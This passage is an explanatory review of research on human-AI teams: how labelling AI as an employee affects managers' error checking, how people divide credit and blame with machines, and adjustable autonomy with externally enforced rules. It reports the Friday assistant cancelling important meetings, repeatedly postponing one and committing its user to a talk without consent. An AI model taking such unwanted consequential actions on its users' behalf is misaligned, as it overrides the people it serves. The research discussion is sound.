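If 23 percent of the 813 managers worked at organisations with AI on the chart, there were about 190 of them, or a little over 60 for each description, so the estimates for this group are imprecise. The label's effect on the F1 score was 0.084 lower for these managers than for the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.16.

Researchers who look at enough subgroups can usually find an effect in one even when there is no average effect, so it matters whether they chose the subgroup in advance. The public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the outcomes and descriptions and gives a planned sample of about 790 managers for the analysis, but it does not mention organizational charts. The detailed analysis plan is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the researchers planned this subgroup in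 advance.

The researchers asked about the charts before the experiment, so the label cannot have influenced those answers. They also tested whether daily use of AI, working in the technology industry or working for a large company produced the same pattern, and none did. But companies were not randomly assigned to put AI on their charts. Managers at companies that did so tended to be more junior and were more likely to say that their direct manager encouraged AI use. These companies were also more likely to present AI as a tool (76 percent against 56 percent) and as a teammate (51 percent against 24 percent), so the chart may partly reflect how much a company talks about AI.

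The descriptions also differed in more than the label. The manager had recently started using the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and people might reasonably check a new program more closely than an established one. The result for Alex counts somewhat against this explanation, because he had also been on the team for six months and managers did not check his work any less well. Still, six months may reassure people more about software than about a recent hire.

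Wiles and colleagues marked the March 2026 draft as preliminary. It dates the study to January 2025, a year before the registration, but the days of the month match the registered schedule, so the year is probably a typing error. Three of the four researchers work for BCG, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI. BCG therefore has an interest in the subject, although a finding that "AI employees" lead to worse checking would not obviously help it sell them.

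### Where the 18 percent comes from

Many readers will have seen a different figure, that managers identified 18 percent fewer errors when the AI was labelled an employee. It appears in BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary of a May 2026 Harvard Business Review article by Kropp and three colleagues. The summary also reports changes in accountability of 9 and 8 percentage points, which match the March draft's figures for managers with AI on the chart. The 18 percent therefore almost certainly describes the same subgroup, but the summary attributes it to a study of more than 1,200 managers and does not mention the subgroup.

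BCG gave no reason for the change from 16 to 18 percent, but the wording may explain most of it. The 16 percent describes the F1 score, which also counts false alarms, while "fewer errors" suggests recall. In the March draft, recall fell by 0.071 from 0.37, or about 19 percent. Later versions of the paper also differ slightly. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reported 16 percent from a July version, while HeadTopics' *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？*, a Japanese news summary, reported 17 percent from a version with a different subtitle.

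Rogelberg's omission of the subgroup matters more than a difference of two percentage points, because she described the weaker checking as a result for everyone who read about an AI employee. She also reported that these people worried more about AI replacing them, but in the March draft the experiment did not significantly change such worries. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for an MIT research initiative, reported both the negligible overall difference and the effect in the subgroup.

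### The accountability wedge

Wiles and colleagues think the label changes who managers feel is responsible. A manager who drafts a budget with a tool feels responsible for its mistakes, but if ALEX-3 drafts it, she feels she is supervising somebody else's work. A company can retrain or dismiss Alex for careless work, but ALEX-3 faces no such consequences, and the manager who signed the budget still has to answer for it. The researchers call this gap between felt responsibility and real consequences an "accountability wedge". One manager they interviewed said nobody would give the AI a low performance review for a mistake, "but it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

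Wiles told HRD that a person who makes a mistake in a spreadsheet thinks "I made a mistake", but that someone who called the spreadsheet Steve might eventually believe Steve had made it. She also suggested a different explanation, that managers trust the AI's work because they assume their company would not have assigned them a bad AI employee.

The results fit the responsibility explanation somewhat better than the confidence explanation. Managers who read about ALEX-3 were no more confident about signing off the documents than those who read about a tool. In the subgroup, both precision and recall fell. Someone who simply trusted ALEX-3 more would probably flag fewer passages, but those should be the most obvious errors, so precision should hold steady or rise. However, the evidence for the fall in precision is weaker than for the fall in recall.

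The evidence on accountability is not strong either. The label's effect on it differed between managers with and without AI on the chart only at the 10 percent significance level, a looser threshold than the usual 5 percent. The managers also divided accountability after reviewing the documents, so those who suspected they had missed a lot may have blamed the AI for that reason. In that case, poor checking led to the shift in responsibility, not the other way round.

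The word "employee" alone cannot explain the result, since managers did no worse with Alex's documents, and in the subgroup they scored about 5 points higher on them than on the tool's. The researchers concluded that AI employees occupy a "hybrid position", in which managers delegate to them as they would to a person but do not monitor them that way. HRD went further and reported that only the human's work got careful scrutiny, but over the whole sample managers checked Alex's documents no better than the tool's.

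Knowing that AI was involved can also make people check more. HealthDay's *Using AI At Work Might Undermine The Boss' Trust In You* (2026) described experiments in which participants supervised employees who wrote social media posts, and could either accept the hours an employee reported or ask for verification. An employee who had done the work alone had a 68 percent chance of being trusted, compared with 24 percent for one who had used AI. The supervisors were checking honesty about hours rather than looking for errors in a draft, but the result suggests that people do not check less merely because a machine did the work.

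Wiles and colleagues recommend that companies name a person who answers for each agent, set minimum standards for review, and ensure that managers don't request a second reviewer instead of making the effort themselves. Companies may need to be explicit about who is responsible, because business leaders in a Wharton survey were divided over who should answer for an AI's serious errors, as Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reported. In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, Fuller (2026) advised companies to treat agents more like employees, by which he meant giving them defined roles, clear limits and regular evaluation, with people responsible for oversight. This is compatible with the recommendations of Wiles and colleagues, and a company could do it without giving the agent a first name. Wiles and colleagues did not test whether naming an owner makes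 managers check more carefully, though they could have done so by adding one sentence to the description of ALEX-3.

### Disagreeing with a tool and with a teammate

The managers had no opinion of their own to defend against ALEX-3. But suppose an operator thinks the missing boat is in the inlet, and the routing agent recommends searching farther north. She has to decide whose judgment to follow. In *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) proposed that how she handles the disagreement will depend on whether she sees the agent as an advanced tool or a humanlike teammate.

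If the operator thinks of the agent as a tool, their disagreement is technical, and she can settle it by examining the evidence. Matthews and colleagues illustrate this with the Brunswik lens model, which treats a judgment as a weighted combination of clues. She and the agent might both use the tide and the wind to estimate where the boat has drifted, but she might give more weight to the tide. They could check both sets of weights against where earlier boats turned up, then adopt the better set or one in between.

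If she thinks of the agent as a teammate, she may see the disagreement as a problem in their relationship and feel that the agent is ignoring her experience or failing to support her. Data on drifting boats would not address that complaint. Matthews and colleagues argue that settling such a disagreement takes relationship trust, meaning confidence in the other party's sincerity and goodwill, and social skills such as seeing the other's point of view. They suggest that an agent could use conversation to help reach a compromise.

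They called the theory preliminary because people have had few humanlike conflicts with AI for researchers to study. Some findings are consistent with it. In a simulated mission, US Air Force fighter pilots collaborated better with an automated teammate that communicated benevolently, but the study varied the machine's behaviour, not its label. According to the theory, whether someone sees a machine as a tool or a teammate depends on its design and on the person, so employees may argue with an agent as they would with a colleague even if their organisation calls it a tool.

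It is also unclear whether a teammate's disagreement would lead to over-reliance or under-reliance. The operator might accept a bad route to avoid a quarrel, or reject a good one because the agent had annoyed her. The experiments on labels do not show which is more likely. Wiles and colleagues planted errors but did not ask managers to choose between their own answer and the AI's. In the desert experiment by Nass and colleagues, the team name did not affect how far students moved toward the computer's ranking. But that ranking was a rearrangement of each student's own, so moving toward it could not show whether students accepted good advice more readily than bad.

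When operators disagreed with older automation, they often ignored it and used their own judgment. This is under-reliance when the machine is right, and it keeps operators from learning when to trust it. The routing agent's operator can ignore its routes only because the drone waits for her approval. Matthews and colleagues expect that when people have to accept a machine's decision, a disagreement about the task can turn into resentment of the machine, as it can between coworkers.

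## Credit and blame after a joint result

The managers who reviewed ALEX-3's documents divided up accountability before the errors had caused any harm. When a failure does cause harm, more people want to know who was at fault. Suppose the routing agent proposes a detour that skips the inlet, the operator approves it, and a fisherman later finds the missing boat in the inlet, too late to save the crew. The operator, her supervisor, the families and an investigator may all ask how much of this was the operator's doing and how much was the agent's. Researchers have tested whether people answer differently when the partner is a machine instead of a person, or when the same machine has a different name. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they asked different questions.

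### Causing, answering for, blaming and crediting

Something causes a result if the result would have been different without it. The storm helped cause the failed search, but it isn't responsible, because responsibility depends on duties and control. The operator is responsible for the search whether it goes well or badly, because the coastguard put her in charge and she could have rejected the route. Blame implies wrongdoing, such as approving a route without reading the list of areas it skipped, so she could be responsible for a failed search without deserving blame.

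People don't always assign credit for a success the same way they assign blame for a failure. They might praise the agent for a clever route but never think of blaming it for a bad one.

Wanting to punish somebody is different from blaming them. *People may punish, not blame robots* (2021) reports three studies of how people respond to a robot that admits it did wrong. People who watched online videos seemed more willing to punish an unemotional robot than to blame it, but people in the laboratory were unwilling to do either. Measuring only punishment could therefore give a misleading picture of blame, and responses to a robot on a screen may not predict how people treat one in the room.

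### A fixed total or separate scores

Researchers measure judgments of credit and blame in two main ways. They ask people either to rate each party separately or to divide a fixed total between the two, often with a slider that has one name at 0 and the other at 100.

Suppose an investigator rates responsibility for the failed search from 0 to 10, once after reading that the agent was a "route planner" and once after reading that it was a "teammate". If she sets a slider in proportion to her ratings, the two methods give these results:

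| Description of the agent | Operator's rating | Agent's rating | Operator's share on a slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | 6 | 2 | 75 |
| Teammate | 6 | 4 | 60 |

On the slider, the word "teammate" appears to take 15 points of responsibility off the operator. In the separate ratings, the investigator is exactly as critical of her as before and more critical of the agent. A slider suits cases where the total is fixed, as when a court divides damages between two companies, but it cannot record that both parties deserve a lot of blame or that neither deserves any.

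In the first two experiments of *Hazardous machinery*, people read about accidents involving machines. They attributed more agency to a machine described as an "autonomous robot" than to one described as a "machine", and blamed it more. But they blamed the humans responsible for its safe operation about as much under either description. A slider dividing blame between the machine and those humans would have made the humans seem less to blame when the machine was called an autonomous robot.

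People sometimes treat blame as a fixed total. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) described accidents in driving, medicine and war in which a person and a machine each acted independently. In its third study, the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. Whether blame trades off in this way may depend on the human's role. Someone with a standing duty to keep a machine safe has failed in that duty whatever the machine is called, whereas a driver who happened to be on the same road looks more innocent once the other car is clearly at fault.

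This affects how we should read the managers' experiment. The managers had a fixed 100 points to divide, so any extra points for ALEX-3 left fewer for someone else. Managers with AI on the organizational chart kept fewer points for themselves when they read about ALEX-3. They may have felt less responsible, or they may have felt just as responsible and thought ALEX-3 was responsible too. They also caught a smaller share of errors, and that result doesn't depend on how they divided the points.

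### A robot as subordinate, peer or supervisor

*Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (Hinds, Roberts and Jones, 2004) used separate ratings in one of the first controlled experiments to compare human and robot coworkers. In the experiment, 292 students each spent about 20 minutes collecting parts from cabinets with a partner called Chip. The student read out a list, while Chip knew where each part was and carried the bins. Chip was a man, a humanlike robot or a machinelike robot. The two robots were the same machine with different coverings. One had a face, hair, a denim shirt and a baseball cap, and the other was a silver box. The man who played the human Chip also remotely controlled the robot and spoke for it.

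The written instructions described Chip as the student's subordinate, peer or supervisor. The researchers built in small problems, such as too few parts of the right color, to give students something to assign blame for. Every student then received the same scores for the four bins, ranging from 72 to 100 percent, and answered questions on seven-point scales.

| Partner | Student's own sense of responsibility | Credit to the partner | Blame to the partner |
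|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 4.81 | 4.54 | 3.27 |
| Humanlike robot | 4.64 | 4.50 | 3.39 |
| Machinelike robot | 5.02 | 4.13 | 3.30 |

Students felt about as responsible working with a robot as with a man (4.83 for the two robots together), and they blamed the robot as much as the man. The robot's appearance mattered more than the fact that it was a robot. Students felt more responsible working with the silver box than with the robot in a baseball cap, and gave the silver box less credit. They felt most responsible, at 5.24, when the silver box was their subordinate, the condition in which the robot was most like a tool.

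Hinds and colleagues suggested that a machinelike robot may suit work in which the machine is unreliable and people need to feel personally responsible, while a humanlike robot might suit work in which that feeling would be too much to bear. But their humanlike robot averaged only 3.69 out of 7 for human likeness in a pilot study.

The rank in the instructions had a less expected effect. Students gave a robot supervisor less credit than a robot peer or subordinate (4.08, against 4.39 and 4.47) and more blame (3.83, against 3.07 and 3.13). Hinds and colleagues compared this to the cartoon *Dilbert*, in which the boss is undeserving and causes most of the problems. Chip had no special skill that would justify the rank, and the students were young enough to have a low opinion of bosses. Because credit and blame moved in opposite directions, a single score for "responsibility" would have hidden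 the effect.

"Peer" is the closest of the three ranks to "teammate", and students gave robot peers almost the same credit and blame as they gave robot subordinates. But students who worked with a peer felt nearly as much in charge as those with a subordinate, so the instructions may not have made the two ranks feel different.

How responsible students felt was almost unrelated to how much they relied on Chip (a correlation of -0.06). This is a small reason not to assume that the managers with AI on the chart checked badly because they felt less accountable, although sorting parts is very different from reviewing a budget.

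In another experiment, two people of the same gender and a robot worked on a desert survival problem, similar to the task Nass and colleagues gave to students and a computer. The experimenters arranged for each group to succeed at one task and fail at another. Participants blamed themselves most, the robot less, and the other person least. They gave the robot more credit than themselves, and gave their two partners similar credit. A robot can evidently draw more blame than a human partner, at least when participants can compare the two in the same group. People may also be reluctant to criticise a stranger they have just worked with, but willing to criticise a robot.

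### Sharing a mistake with an AI

The most recent and largest of these studies points the other way. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked 1,801 people in four vignette experiments to imagine a bank's loan team made up of one employee and either a colleague or "an Artificial Intelligence system". An audit then found that the team had made a mistake, but not which member had made it. Participants used sliders to divide responsibility between the two. In some versions they imagined being the employee, and in others they judged somebody else.

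| Study | People | Mistake | Whose share | With a human partner | With an AI partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discriminatory lending | Own | 40.8 | 47.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 602 | Falsified financial information | Someone else's | 51.4 | 64.6 | 13.2 |
| 2 | | Wrong file numbers | Someone else's | 53.8 | 65.0 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 296 | Loans that clients could not repay | Own | 48.5 | 58.9 | 10.4 |
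| 4 | 601 | Discriminatory lending | Someone else's | 55.1 | 64.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | | Discriminatory lending | Own | 45.3 | 55.6 | 10.3 |

The human employee received more responsibility with an AI partner in every comparison. For the falsified information, the paper's summary table gives 65.59 points with an AI partner, but its text gives 64.59. The text is almost certainly right, because the paper reports an average effect of 12.15 points in Study 2, exactly halfway between 13.17 and 11.13. The differences across the four studies therefore run from 7 to about 13 points.

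Nyilasy and colleagues were surprised that people would take on responsibility, since people usually shift blame away from themselves. Participants in Study 4 did shift blame this way, assigning themselves about 9 points less responsibility than they assigned to an employee called Jo. But an AI partner raised the human's share by about the same amount whether that human was the participant or Jo. The effect was also much the same for a clerical slip as for falsified documents.

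Although the human was given more responsibility, participants with an AI partner in Study 1 still gave the AI slightly more than half of it. Their answers also varied more than those of people with a human partner (a standard deviation of 33 points against 24), which suggests that people disagree more about how to judge a machine than about how to judge a colleague.

The researchers attribute the effect to people seeing an AI as less free to choose. In Study 2, participants used sliders to show which team member had more freedom, independence and say in the work. They gave the human employee about 53 points when the partner was human and 71 when it was an AI. This difference statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.15-point effect. However, participants answered these questions after assigning responsibility, so some may have rated the human's freedom higher to justify their earlier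 answer.

Study 3 tested whether the AI threatened people's sense of their own worth, and found no sign that this explained the effect. In Study 4, participants thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but their ratings of its mind did not predict how they divided responsibility. The researchers concluded that people care about whether a partner is free to act, not how clever it seems. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because no study measured freedom and mind together. The four questions about mind also ranged from making plans to understanding how others feel. In *Hazardous machinery*, perceived agency was associated with blame but perceived experience was not, so a score that mixes the two could miss an effect of agency.

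The wording of the sliders may have enlarged the effect. In Study 2, the score averaged three answers about whom the outcome mainly depended on, who was most responsible, and who should take most of the punishment. A participant who thinks it pointless to punish software will push the punishment slider toward the human, whoever made the mistake. Study 1 used one slider, about responsibility, and found the smallest difference. Study 4 used three sliders with the same kind of mistake as Study 1, and the difference was about 3 points larger for people judging themselves. This is consistent with the wording having an effect, though a gap of that size could be chance.

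Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their studies in advance, but they published their data and code. All four studies concern bank loans, and the researchers acknowledged that people might divide responsibility differently in a real dispute than they say they would. They argue that teaming with AI brings different rules of responsibility from using AI as a tool, but their studies only compared an AI partner with a human one, and no participants read about an AI tool.

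### How much freedom the machine has

If people excuse a machine because it lacks freedom, they should blame it more when it has some. Experiments that vary the machine's freedom test this better than asking participants to rate on a slider how free it seems, because the researchers decide which description each participant reads.

Furlough, Stokes and Gillan of NC State asked 164 people to assign blame for errors that could have come from a person, a robot or the surroundings. Participants blamed a robot described as autonomous almost as much as the person, and a robot without autonomy almost as little as the surroundings. Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, had earlier studied autonomy and transparency, meaning whether a robot explained its behaviour. People gave a more autonomous robot more of the credit and blame, and gave themselves and their coworkers less. When the robot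 explained itself, people blamed their coworkers less but blamed the robot no less.

Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, proposed that people blame an AI when they think it capable of a guilty state of mind, such as knowing that its action might hurt someone. On this account, a machine without freedom of action could still be blamed for giving advice that it "knew" was dangerous. The routing agent fits this description. At level 5 it has no authority to turn the drone, but it knows that its detour skips the inlet, in the limited sense that it puts the inlet on a list.

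Blame also depends on the person's part in the work. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* that participants blamed someone driving an ordinary car more than the user of an autonomous car that caused the same harm. Participants also blamed soldiers who did their own fighting more than those who left it to autonomous robots. They shifted blame elsewhere when the human was less involved or did not know about the programming that led to the harm.

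These findings suggest that the level of automation would affect the operator's share of the blame more predictably than the agent's name would. If the drone had turned at level 7, without waiting for her approval, an investigator would probably look harder at the software and at the people who let it act alone. This is an inference, because none of these experiments used the ten levels.

### When both make a mistake

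Many accidents with automated systems involve a machine that did something wrong and a person who failed to catch it. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020), participants judged hypothetical accidents in which a car with two drivers, one of whom could be a machine, killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

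Awad and colleagues worried that the public would react too mildly to faults in automated cars, and that juries would then fail to hold manufacturers to a safe standard. They suggested that legislators might have to set the rules instead.

Meier and colleagues found no such leniency. Their 628 participants blamed whichever party had broken a rule, human or machine alike. The machines in the study acted independently, whereas in a car with shared control the human and the machine are each there partly to correct the other. People may expect a human supervisor to catch the machine's errors without expecting the machine to catch the supervisor's. If so, the operator who approves the routing agent's detour is in the worse position, because approving routes is a kind of supervision.

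The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave this position a name in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal force of a failure, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control room light misled operators about whether a valve had closed, yet official accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes.

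In a moral crumple zone, a person is wrongly blamed for something she had little power to prevent. The results of Nyilasy and colleagues are consistent with this, but they don't show that the extra points were unfair. Their vignettes didn't specify whether the employee could see the AI's reasoning, overrule it or take time to check. She might deserve more than half of the responsibility if she could do all of these things, but very little if she could do none of them.

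The distinction matters for Shneiderman's argument that people must answer for what machines do. That rule protects the public if the responsible person has real control, such as the manufacturer or the manager who set the time limit for a veto, but it creates a crumple zone if that person is only the one nearest the machine. Nyilasy and colleagues therefore advised companies to specify who can override an AI, when to refer a decision upwards, and which of the AI's recommendations are binding, and to record how each decision was made.

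### Credit for a success

Researchers have studied shared credit less than shared blame. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein et al., 2020) begins with a portrait made with AI that sold at Christie's for $432,000. Several parties could claim credit for it, including the artists who chose it, the programmers who wrote the software and the painters whose work the software learned from. The study found that people differed in how humanlike they thought the AI was, and that these differences correlated with how they divided credit and responsibility.

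They then varied the language, describing the AI to some participants as a tool and to others as an agent. The wording changed how humanlike the AI seemed, which affected what people thought the artists and the technologists deserved. This is close to a test of Shneiderman's concern about metaphors. Artists have a practical reason to prefer "tool", since "agent" can lead people to ask what was left for the artist to do.

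However, calling a system a tool may not keep all of the credit and blame with people. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) described drivers whose cars had either an AI-powered or a purely mechanical warning system. Participants regarded both systems as mere tools, but they saw only the AI as sharing responsibility with the driver. They also gave the AI more credit when the driver avoided an accident than blame when the driver crashed.

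If that pattern holds for the routing agent, people would credit the software for good searches and blame the operator for bad ones. After a year of searches, the coastguard might conclude that it has an excellent system and a mediocre operator, even if the two contributed equally to the successes and the failures.

### Comparing the comparisons

The managers' experiment by Wiles and colleagues seemed to show that people put more of the accountability on an AI when it is presented as an employee than when it is presented as a tool. The loan experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues seemed to show that people put less of it on an AI partner than on a human one. The findings can both be right because the first compares two ways of presenting an AI and the second compares an AI with a human.

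Suppose people have 100 points of blame to assign for a failed coastguard search, and would give 20 to a tool, 30 to an AI teammate or 45 to a human colleague. The operator gets the rest, which is 80, 70 or 55. Her share falls by 10 points if the coastguard renames its tool a teammate, and rises by 15 if it replaces her human colleague with the AI teammate. Headlines about these two changes could both be accurate but would appear to contradict each other.

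| Comparison | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI employee and AI tool | Wiles and colleagues | More accountability for the employee (27 points against 19), among managers with AI on the chart |
| "Autonomous robot" and "machine" | *Hazardous machinery* | More blame for the autonomous robot |
| AI partner and human partner, on a slider | Nyilasy and colleagues | 7 to 13 points less for the AI |
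| Robot partner and human partner, rated separately | Hinds and colleagues | No clear difference in blame |
| Machine and person who broke the same rule | Meier and colleagues | No clear difference in blame |

The order of the three numbers in the example is plausible but not established. Several experiments support the lower half, in which a machine with a title or a description of autonomy gets more blame than a plain tool, though the managers' result comes from a subgroup. The upper half, which compares the machine with a human partner, has weaker support. People assigned less responsibility to an AI than to a human partner in the loan vignettes, but they blamed the robot and the human about equally in the parts depot and blamed the robot more in the groups of three. Kneer and Stuart also noted that some earlier studies had found people more lenient toward AI than toward humans, while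 others had found them harsher.

The choice of scale explains only part of this. A slider moves toward the human when people hold the machine less responsible, even if their view of the human hasn't changed. But the students in the parts depot did not blame the robot any less either. The stakes may explain more. A missing green connector does little harm, whereas a bank that discriminates against its customers has done something wrong, and people may look for a person to blame when the fault is moral. The clerical slip in Study 2 counts against this explanation, because it moved the slider almost as far as the falsified documents did.

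The managers and the loan employees also worked with the AI in different ways. ALEX-3 produced a draft that the manager reviewed as a boss, so there was an author other than the manager to hold accountable. The loan team made a single decision, and participants could not tell from the vignette who had contributed what. An AI that finishes its own work under its own name may attract more blame than one that takes part in a shared decision, whatever its title.

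None of these experiments kept the failure the same while varying whether the partner was described as a tool, an AI teammate or a human colleague, and also had people rate each party separately. Wiles and colleagues came closest with their three descriptions, but their managers divided a fixed number of points and had not seen any harm result. The experiments also do not show whether attributions change what people do next. An operator who expects to take most of the blame for any bad detour might start rejecting good ones to protect herself. If she expects the agent to share the blame, she might stop reading the list of areas it skips.

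## Adjustable autonomy and delegation under explicit policies

The routing agent needs the operator's approval for every detour, whether she is watching one drone or four. If it could make minor detours by itself, she would have more time to think about the ones that skip a search area. Adjustable autonomy lets people, the machine or a set of rules raise or lower the machine's freedom to act during the work. Its supporters don't think a machine needs one fixed role, because the same drone could wait for orders near a busy harbour and act alone over open sea. Many of them also want explicit policies, which are enforceable rules about what a machine may do, must do or must not do.

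### Who changes the setting

Suppose the drone can work at level 5 of automation, where it waits for approval to turn, or at level 7, where it turns and then informs the operator. Designers can let a person or the machine switch between these levels, or they can write a rule that determines when to switch.

- **The operator switches.** She moves the drone to level 7 when a second drone needs her attention, and back when she is free. She knows the current setting because she chose it, but she has to remember to change it when she is busiest.
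- **The drone switches.** It moves itself to level 7 when she has not answered for several minutes. This takes no effort from her, but she may not notice, and may think the drone is still waiting for her.
- **A rule switches.** The coastguard requires level 5 near an airfield, whatever the operator or the drone would choose. Everyone can learn the rule beforehand, but its authors have to foresee the situations where it matters.

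Fischer would call a drone adaptable if the operator changes its settings, and adaptive if it changes them itself. A design can combine these arrangements, for example by letting the drone change its own settings, but only to ones the operator has allowed and never near an airfield. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) sorted adaptive systems by how they change their behaviour and by what triggers the change. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, by Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, advised only moderate automation of decisions for Army robots unless the machine is fully reliable.

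### An assistant that cancelled meetings

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) described software assistants that adjusted their own autonomy in daily use at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each user had an assistant, called Friday, that tracked the user's location, told colleagues when the user would be late, postponed meetings, volunteered the user to give talks and ordered lunch. Friday often could not determine what its user intended, but asking every time would have caused too many interruptions.

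The first version of Friday learned from each user's past answers what to decide and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, and colleagues sometimes sat in a meeting room waiting for news that never came. The researchers added a time limit, so that Friday made the decision itself if its user did not answer within five minutes. Performance improved, but when the system ran around the clock it failed in at least four ways:

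- Friday cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- It cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- It postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- It volunteered Tambe for a talk he did not want to give, after generalising from a few examples and then reaching the time limit.

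The time limit had solved the problem of waiting by forcing Friday to make decisions it was bad at. The 50 delays, by contrast, happened because Friday applied a correct rule each time without accounting for how a long series of short delays would affect everyone else's day.

Earlier designs passed a decision to a person when the machine was uncertain, when a mistake could do serious harm, or when asking had a higher expected value than acting. They commonly assumed that the person would answer promptly. Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handovers that can include steps to allow more time for a decision. Friday might ask its user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if no answer came, ask again, and only then decide.

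To compare such sequences, their model accounts for the quality of each party's decision, the chance that each will answer by a given time, the harm of keeping other people waiting, and the benefits and drawbacks of postponing. Friday used a Markov decision process, which finds the best action in each situation by considering what could happen next and how likely it is. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the model gave a value of about 42 to asking and then deciding, 15 to deciding alone, and -277 to asking and waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first was no better than deciding alone.

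Ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays without asking. Scerri and colleagues reported that the new version never repeated the earlier disasters. Its mistakes were typically small, such as asking a user a few minutes earlier than necessary. But the users were members of the researchers' own institute, and the comparison was with a version that had already failed. Some users also began arriving a minute or two early so that Friday would not treat them as late and delay the meeting.

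### When to stop waiting

Suppose Friday has asked its user a question and will decide for itself after T minutes without an answer. The general formula from Scerri and colleagues gives a simple rule for choosing T if we assume that the user is equally likely to answer in every minute that passes. The symbols are:

- λ is the rate at which the user answers. At 0.2 per minute, an answer takes five minutes on average, which is what the researchers estimated for a user sitting at a workstation.
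- Qh is the quality of the human's decision, and Qa is the quality of the agent's.
- W(t) is the total cost of having kept everyone waiting for t minutes.

If the user answers at time t, the result is worth Qh − W(t). If no answer comes by time T, Friday decides and the result is worth Qa − W(T). The chance of that is e^(−λT). The expected value of a limit of T minutes is therefore:

U(T) = ∫₀ᵀ λe^(−λt) [Qh − W(t)] dt + e^(−λT) [Qa − W(T)]

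To find the best limit, we differentiate with respect to T. The terms in W(T) cancel, which leaves:

U′(T) = e^(−λT) [λ(Qh − Qa) − W′(T)]

This is positive while λ(Qh − Qa) is larger than W′(T), so Friday should keep waiting until the two are equal:

W′(T) = λ(Qh − Qa)

The left side is the loss from waiting a little longer. The right side is the gain, which is the rate at which answers arrive multiplied by how much better the user's decision would be. With λ = 0.2, Qh = 10 and Qa = 6, the gain is 0.2 × 4, or 0.8 points per minute. If W(t) = 0.05t², the loss from waiting rises by 0.1T points per minute, so the two sides are equal at T = 8 minutes. By then, there is about an 80 percent chance that the user has answered.

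| Longest wait | Expected value |
|---|---|
| None (Friday decides at once) | 6.00 |
| 5 minutes | 7.87 |
| 8 minutes | 8.00 |
| 15 minutes | 7.80 |
| No limit | 7.50 |

The exact limit matters little here, since the original five minutes would have been nearly as good as eight. But if Friday is much worse at the decision, with a quality of 1 instead of 6, the best limit is 18 minutes, which is worth 7.57 compared with 6.03 for five minutes. If Friday's quality is 6 but the user takes an hour on average to answer a message on a handheld device, Friday should wait only 40 seconds. No single limit suits all three cases, which is why the researchers thought Friday needed different strategies for different situations.

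A constant response rate is a simplification. It implies that a user who has been silent for half an hour is as likely to answer in the next minute as one who has just received the question. In practice, a long silence may mean that she never saw the message, so the chance of an answer falls and Friday should give up sooner. Scerri and colleagues also noted that, under this assumption, if each minute of waiting does the same harm, an agent that was right to ask should wait forever, because nothing changes as time passes.

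Varying the machine's autonomy is not always worthwhile either. Friday's colleagues ran auctions to choose who would present at research meetings, and conditions changed little from one auction to the next. The researchers replaced the decision process for auctions with three lines of code that collected bids and then decided. On records of three past auctions, the short program closed the bidding at about the same time as the original process.

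### Rules that the machine cannot override

Some users wanted guarantees about Friday's behaviour, so the researchers let them write rules that forbade or required certain actions. Some users prohibited Friday from moving a meeting to lunchtime, and users could also prohibit it from acting alone in the last minutes before a meeting. The rules took priority over expected value, so Friday chose only from actions that complied with them. If one rule required what another forbade, Friday followed the prohibition, but it could also detect the conflict and tell the user.

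Friday checked these rules as part of its own planning. KAoS, a framework developed by Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, manages rules separately from the software agents they govern. Its policies can permit, forbid or require an action. For the search drone, the coastguard might write:

- **Permission:** the routing agent may change course without approval if the detour adds less than two minutes and skips no search area.
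- **Prohibition:** the routing agent must not send the drone within 500 metres of a rescue helicopter.
- **Obligation:** the routing agent must tell the operator within ten seconds whenever the drone leaves its approved route.

When the routing agent requests a turn for the drone, a separate program checks the request against the rules and either passes it on or blocks it. A flaw in the agent's planning therefore cannot make it bypass a rule, and the coastguard can replace the agent without rewriting the rules. Obligations are harder to enforce, because a program cannot block something the agent fails to do. The program must detect that ten seconds have passed without a message, and then send the message itself or raise an alarm.

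Such rules divide a single job among several levels of automation. A short detour runs at level 7, a detour that skips the inlet runs at level 5, and nobody can approve a detour that goes too close to the helicopter. The record of which rule allowed each turn would also help an investigator decide who was responsible, because somebody at the coastguard wrote the rule. However, an outside program can enforce only what it can measure, such as distance from a helicopter, so it cannot enforce an instruction to avoid unnecessary risks.

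### Calling a play

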